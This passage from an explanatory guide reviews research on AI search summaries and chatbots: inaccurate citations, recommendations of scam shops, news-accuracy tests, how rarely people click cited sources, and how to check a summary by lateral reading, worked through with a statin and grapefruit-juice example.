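The domain therefore seems to work as a trust signal, or at least to help a page get into the search results. But it is a poor signal when anybody can publish on the site. On average, eight of each system's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. Sellers of casino pages exploit the same weakness on respected sites, but posting on sites open to users is often free. Some systems were still citing the articles four days after they were deleted.

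Well-known falsehoods may be easier for these systems to handle. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions, written with NewsGuard's researchers, about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the rest of the title. NewsGuard had already fact-checked these stories, and if other outlets had too, a search could turn up rebuttals, whereas nobody had rebutted the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

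### Risky shops

A bad shopping recommendation from a chatbot can cost a reader money. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) describes a test by Podqi, a company with a commercial interest in the problem. Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It counted answers that showed a risky site, meaning one that impersonated a real retailer, posed as a defunct one or sold knockoffs.

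Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, an average of 9% of answers showed a risky site, and about 5% of all answers recommended one (9% × 57%).

Podqi has a reason to make the problem look large, and it chose the questions and decided which sites were risky. For example, questions about regional websites led to more bad answers than others, so a test with fewer of them would have produced lower figures. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the ranking of the three chatbots, provided each got the same ones.

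Smaller brands fared worst. A fake Birkenstock shop competes with a famous site that has many links and years of press coverage, while a small brand's real shop may have barely more links or coverage than a fake one.

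## What can a reader infer from the sources an AI summary cites?

A citation in an AI summary shows only that the system attached a certain page to a certain sentence. It leaves three questions open:

- Is the source reliable?
- Does the page contain the claim?
- Did the summary leave out evidence against it?

A summary can do well on two of these and fail on the third. For example, Reporters Without Borders found AI chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). A chatbot could summarize such an outlet perfectly and still mislead the reader. An article from an excellent newspaper also doesn't support a claim if the article is about something else.

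Opening a cited page helps a reader assess the source and check the claim, but the links in a summary don't lead to evidence it omitted. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles about the claims, so the contrary evidence was available.

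### From supported claims to true ones

In the audit of trending searches, about one claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews lacked citation support, which leaves 89% with support. Suppose that the cited pages are right 95% of the time (an invented figure), and that their mistakes have nothing to do with how faithfully the system summarizes them. The share of claims that are both supported and right is then

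0.89 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85.

The assumption of independence makes little difference here. The share would be 84% if all the wrong pages were cited for supported claims, and 89% if they were all cited for unsupported ones.

But 85% isn't the answer's accuracy, because accuracy depends on how many of the unsupported claims are true, and a reader can't tell that from the citations. The second row of the table uses the 57% support rate that Agnoli and colleagues estimated for health questions.

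| Claims with support | Supported and right | Accuracy if half the unsupported claims are true | Accuracy if all of them are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| 57% | 54% | 76% | 97% |

If the cited sources support 89% of a summary's claims, its accuracy is between 85% and 96%. If they support 57%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 97%, so knowing the share of supported claims hardly narrows the range.

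Unsupported claims also seem to cluster in certain overviews. The average overview in the audit had 13 claims. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only 22% of overviews that long would have no unsupported claims (0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22), but 42% of all overviews had none. Short overviews may explain some of the gap because they contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. Still, a reader who finds one unsupported claim probably has more reason to check the rest.

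None of these figures measure omissions. A summary could list four true benefits of a supplement, each with a sound citation, and score 100% while leaving out a trial that found the supplement dangerous.

### Two tests of AI answers about news

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news passage. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. They asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, then graded the 1,600 answers by hand.

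Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 answers. DeepSeek named the wrong source 115 times out of 200. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages. Readers who click on a dead link will see that it is broken, but they may not notice when a working link leads to the wrong article.

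Few people paste a passage into a chatbot to ask where it came from, and the researchers ran each query only once. They also deliberately chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results, so the test can't measure how much better Google is at this task.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested something closer to normal use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. One question was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

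| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem of any kind | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini had a large effect on the totals. For the other three assistants, an average of about 18% of answers had sourcing problems. Across all four, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems and 14% lacked important context.

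A sourcing problem could mean that the answer gave no source at all, so the 31% isn't comparable with the audit's one claim in nine. Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use its own material where possible. Most people wouldn't do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. The broadcasters' journalists knew that material well, but they were hardly neutral about how AI companies use it.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first test to 37% in the second.

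### What newer tests found

No one seems to have directly repeated either study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026. Meanwhile, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%, while GPT-5 got 85%. The best systems in older tests of this kind had reached roughly 70–80%. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, scores fell by 16 to 17 percentage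 points on average.

This is an improvement, but the scores aren't comparable with the Tow Center's because picking an answer from five options is easier than tracing a passage to its source. Most of the remaining mistakes came from finding the wrong page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account by two of the researchers, attributes 38.8% of the errors to a failure to find relevant material and 32.7% to using a page on the same topic that gave different facts.

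In one such case, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. A reader who opened that site would have found support for the answer, and would have needed a second source to discover the disagreement. The BBC's figure was counted as correct in the test, but that doesn't prove it is right.

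An AI can also answer correctly without citing whoever first reported the story. In one study, every question came from a BBC article, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 90.4% right while almost never citing the BBC. The researchers think how often a model cites the BBC depends mostly on whether the company behind it respects the BBC's restrictions on copying its site.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small falsehood. Four that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on altered ones. So it is safer to ask "Does magnesium help with cramps?" than "Why does magnesium help with cramps?", because the second question assumes that it helps.

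Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes another 2026 test, in which staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to the whole country. Such answers could be wrong even if the cited page supported them.

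Results for chatbots may not apply to the AI summaries in search results. In NPR's test with false stories from China, Iran and Russia, chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Do people open the links?

Very few people click on the sources an AI summary cites, at least on Google. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025, which included 91,121 visits to Google's search pages.

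| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is approximate because the researchers collected the search pages again in April, when some overviews may have changed, and counted clicks on only the first three sources in each. But even if the true figure were 5%, 95% of visits would not lead to a click on a cited source.

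The questions that produce overviews may need less reading, so the records alone can't prove that overviews cause people to click less. The difference in clicks remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for search wording and each person's habits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites stronger evidence from a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches.

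In surveys, people claim to click much more often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey for a British publishers' association. When shown a Google search with an AI Overview, 34% said they would click on at least one link to a media site, compared with 26% of ChatGPT users. The survey covered a different country and counted different links, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 34% and 1%.

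### How citations affect trust

In a randomized experiment on a sample representative of the US population, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that links and citations raised people's trust in AI search results even when those references were incorrect or invented.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five, and made some of the citations random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

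More citations also seem to make an answer more attractive. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers about 24,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two AI systems. They tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Answers with more citations may differ in other ways too, so an experiment that varied only the citations would give stronger evidence.

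According to the signalling argument, a citation should tell a reader little unless someone checks it, because an AI system can attach a link to a false sentence as easily as to a true one. In the health test by Agnoli and colleagues, overviews without citations did about as well as overviews with citations.

People seem to notice which publishers an AI answer cites. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports survey evidence that publishers' names help make AI answers plausible, although publishers have an obvious interest in that finding. Columbia Journalism Review quotes BBC researchers who concluded that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. The BBC earned that trust with its own reporting, but it did not write the AI's answer. Errors can also hurt the publisher's reputation.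 In related BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

It is less clear whether people notice weak sources. In *Search Arena*, people generally preferred answers that cited community sites, where anyone can post. This doesn't show that they chose badly, because such a site may well be the best source for a question about a software bug.

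### What a summary removes

Someone reading a web page can see who wrote it and when, what the site advertises, and what comes before and after the claim. They can usually also click through to a page about the owner. An AI summary replaces most of this with a link. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not show an overview's sources until the reader taps "Show more".

An EBU manager quoted by Advanced Television complains that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". The publisher's name can also be missing from the text of an answer. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested AI models on 140 Canadian news articles with web search turned on, and found that 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian outlet but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

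Some of the trust signals that an AI summary can hide matter more than others. Health pages with a named author were hardly more accurate than those without one, so readers who don't see the byline may lose little help in judging accuracy, though they can't look up the writer's other work. The number of ads didn't predict accuracy much either. At least half of the pages that Google's overviews cite carry display advertising, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Columbia Journalism Review describes two small interview studies in which people preferred AI tools partly because publishers' sites were full of ads and paywalls. But a page that exists only to sell a wrist splint is a much worse source on wrist pain than a hospital's page, and a summary can hide that difference.

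The date and the surrounding text matter more. An old page can give an answer that was correct when it was written but no longer is. The surrounding text can show that a passage isn't meant literally. In a June 2025 test, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as evidence. Most listeners would have realized the segment was satire.

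The citations in that answer were no help. The link for the Radio France material led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. For another claim, Gemini referred to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*.

### Lateral reading

Readers who open the cited page can see the byline and date that the summary leaves out, but an invented author or a cloned site can easily make a page look respectable. Professional fact-checkers therefore spend little time examining an unfamiliar site. They open new tabs to find what other people have written about it, which researchers call lateral reading.

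In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for American pediatricians, and the College is a much smaller group that broke away in 2002 after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples.

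Both sites looked professional. The historians and students mostly stayed on the two sites, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. Most of the students judged the College's site more reliable. The fact-checkers soon left both sites to find out who the two groups were, and reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. The historians were experts at analyzing documents, so close reading alone evidently isn't enough to judge a site's reliability.

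Schools can teach lateral reading, which means checking what other sites say about a source. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022), teachers in one American school district gave 271 high school students six 50-minute lessons in it. These students improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched existing classes instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes could explain part of the gain.

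Searching online to check a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. A search that repeats the story's wording can easily bring up more pages making the same claim, so it helps to search for the publisher's name or to phrase the question neutrally.

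### Checking one health answer

Suppose a woman in Britain takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and asks whether she can drink grapefruit juice. She reads in an AI summary that people on statins should avoid it, with a citation to an online pharmacy's blog. The summary and the blog are invented, but the medical advice in the last step is real.

1. She opens the cited page. The link works, and someone updated the article this year.
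2. She searches the page for "grapefruit" and reads the whole paragraph. It warns people taking simvastatin, another statin, to avoid the juice. It doesn't mention atorvastatin.
3. She finds out who answers for the page. The article has no author, but it names the pharmacy. She looks the pharmacy up in the public register of the General Pharmaceutical Council, the regulator, instead of trusting a logo on the site. The pharmacy is registered, so a real business is responsible for the advice.
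4. She looks for an independent source. The National Health Service tells people on simvastatin not to drink grapefruit juice, but it warns people on atorvastatin only against large amounts. The US Food and Drug Administration lists both drugs among those that grapefruit juice can affect.

The blog was accurate and the pharmacy was genuine, but the summary wrongly applied a warning about one drug to all statins. No trust signal on the page could have revealed that mistake. She found it in the second step by reading the paragraph, and in the fourth step she found the answer for her own medicine. If she drinks a lot of grapefruit juice, she should ask a pharmacist, and she shouldn't stop taking the drug because of a search result.

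She could have asked a second chatbot instead, but its agreement would mean little if it had used the same blog. Suppose that two pages each have a 5% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.3%.

If one page copied the other, the chance is still 5%, however many chatbots cite them.

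Two AI answers could link to different sites but rely on the same reporter. In the Tow Center's test, some tools cited copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals. The models behind the two answers may also have learned the same mistake from similar training data. For the question about grapefruit, the National Health Service's own page is therefore a better second opinion than another AI answer.
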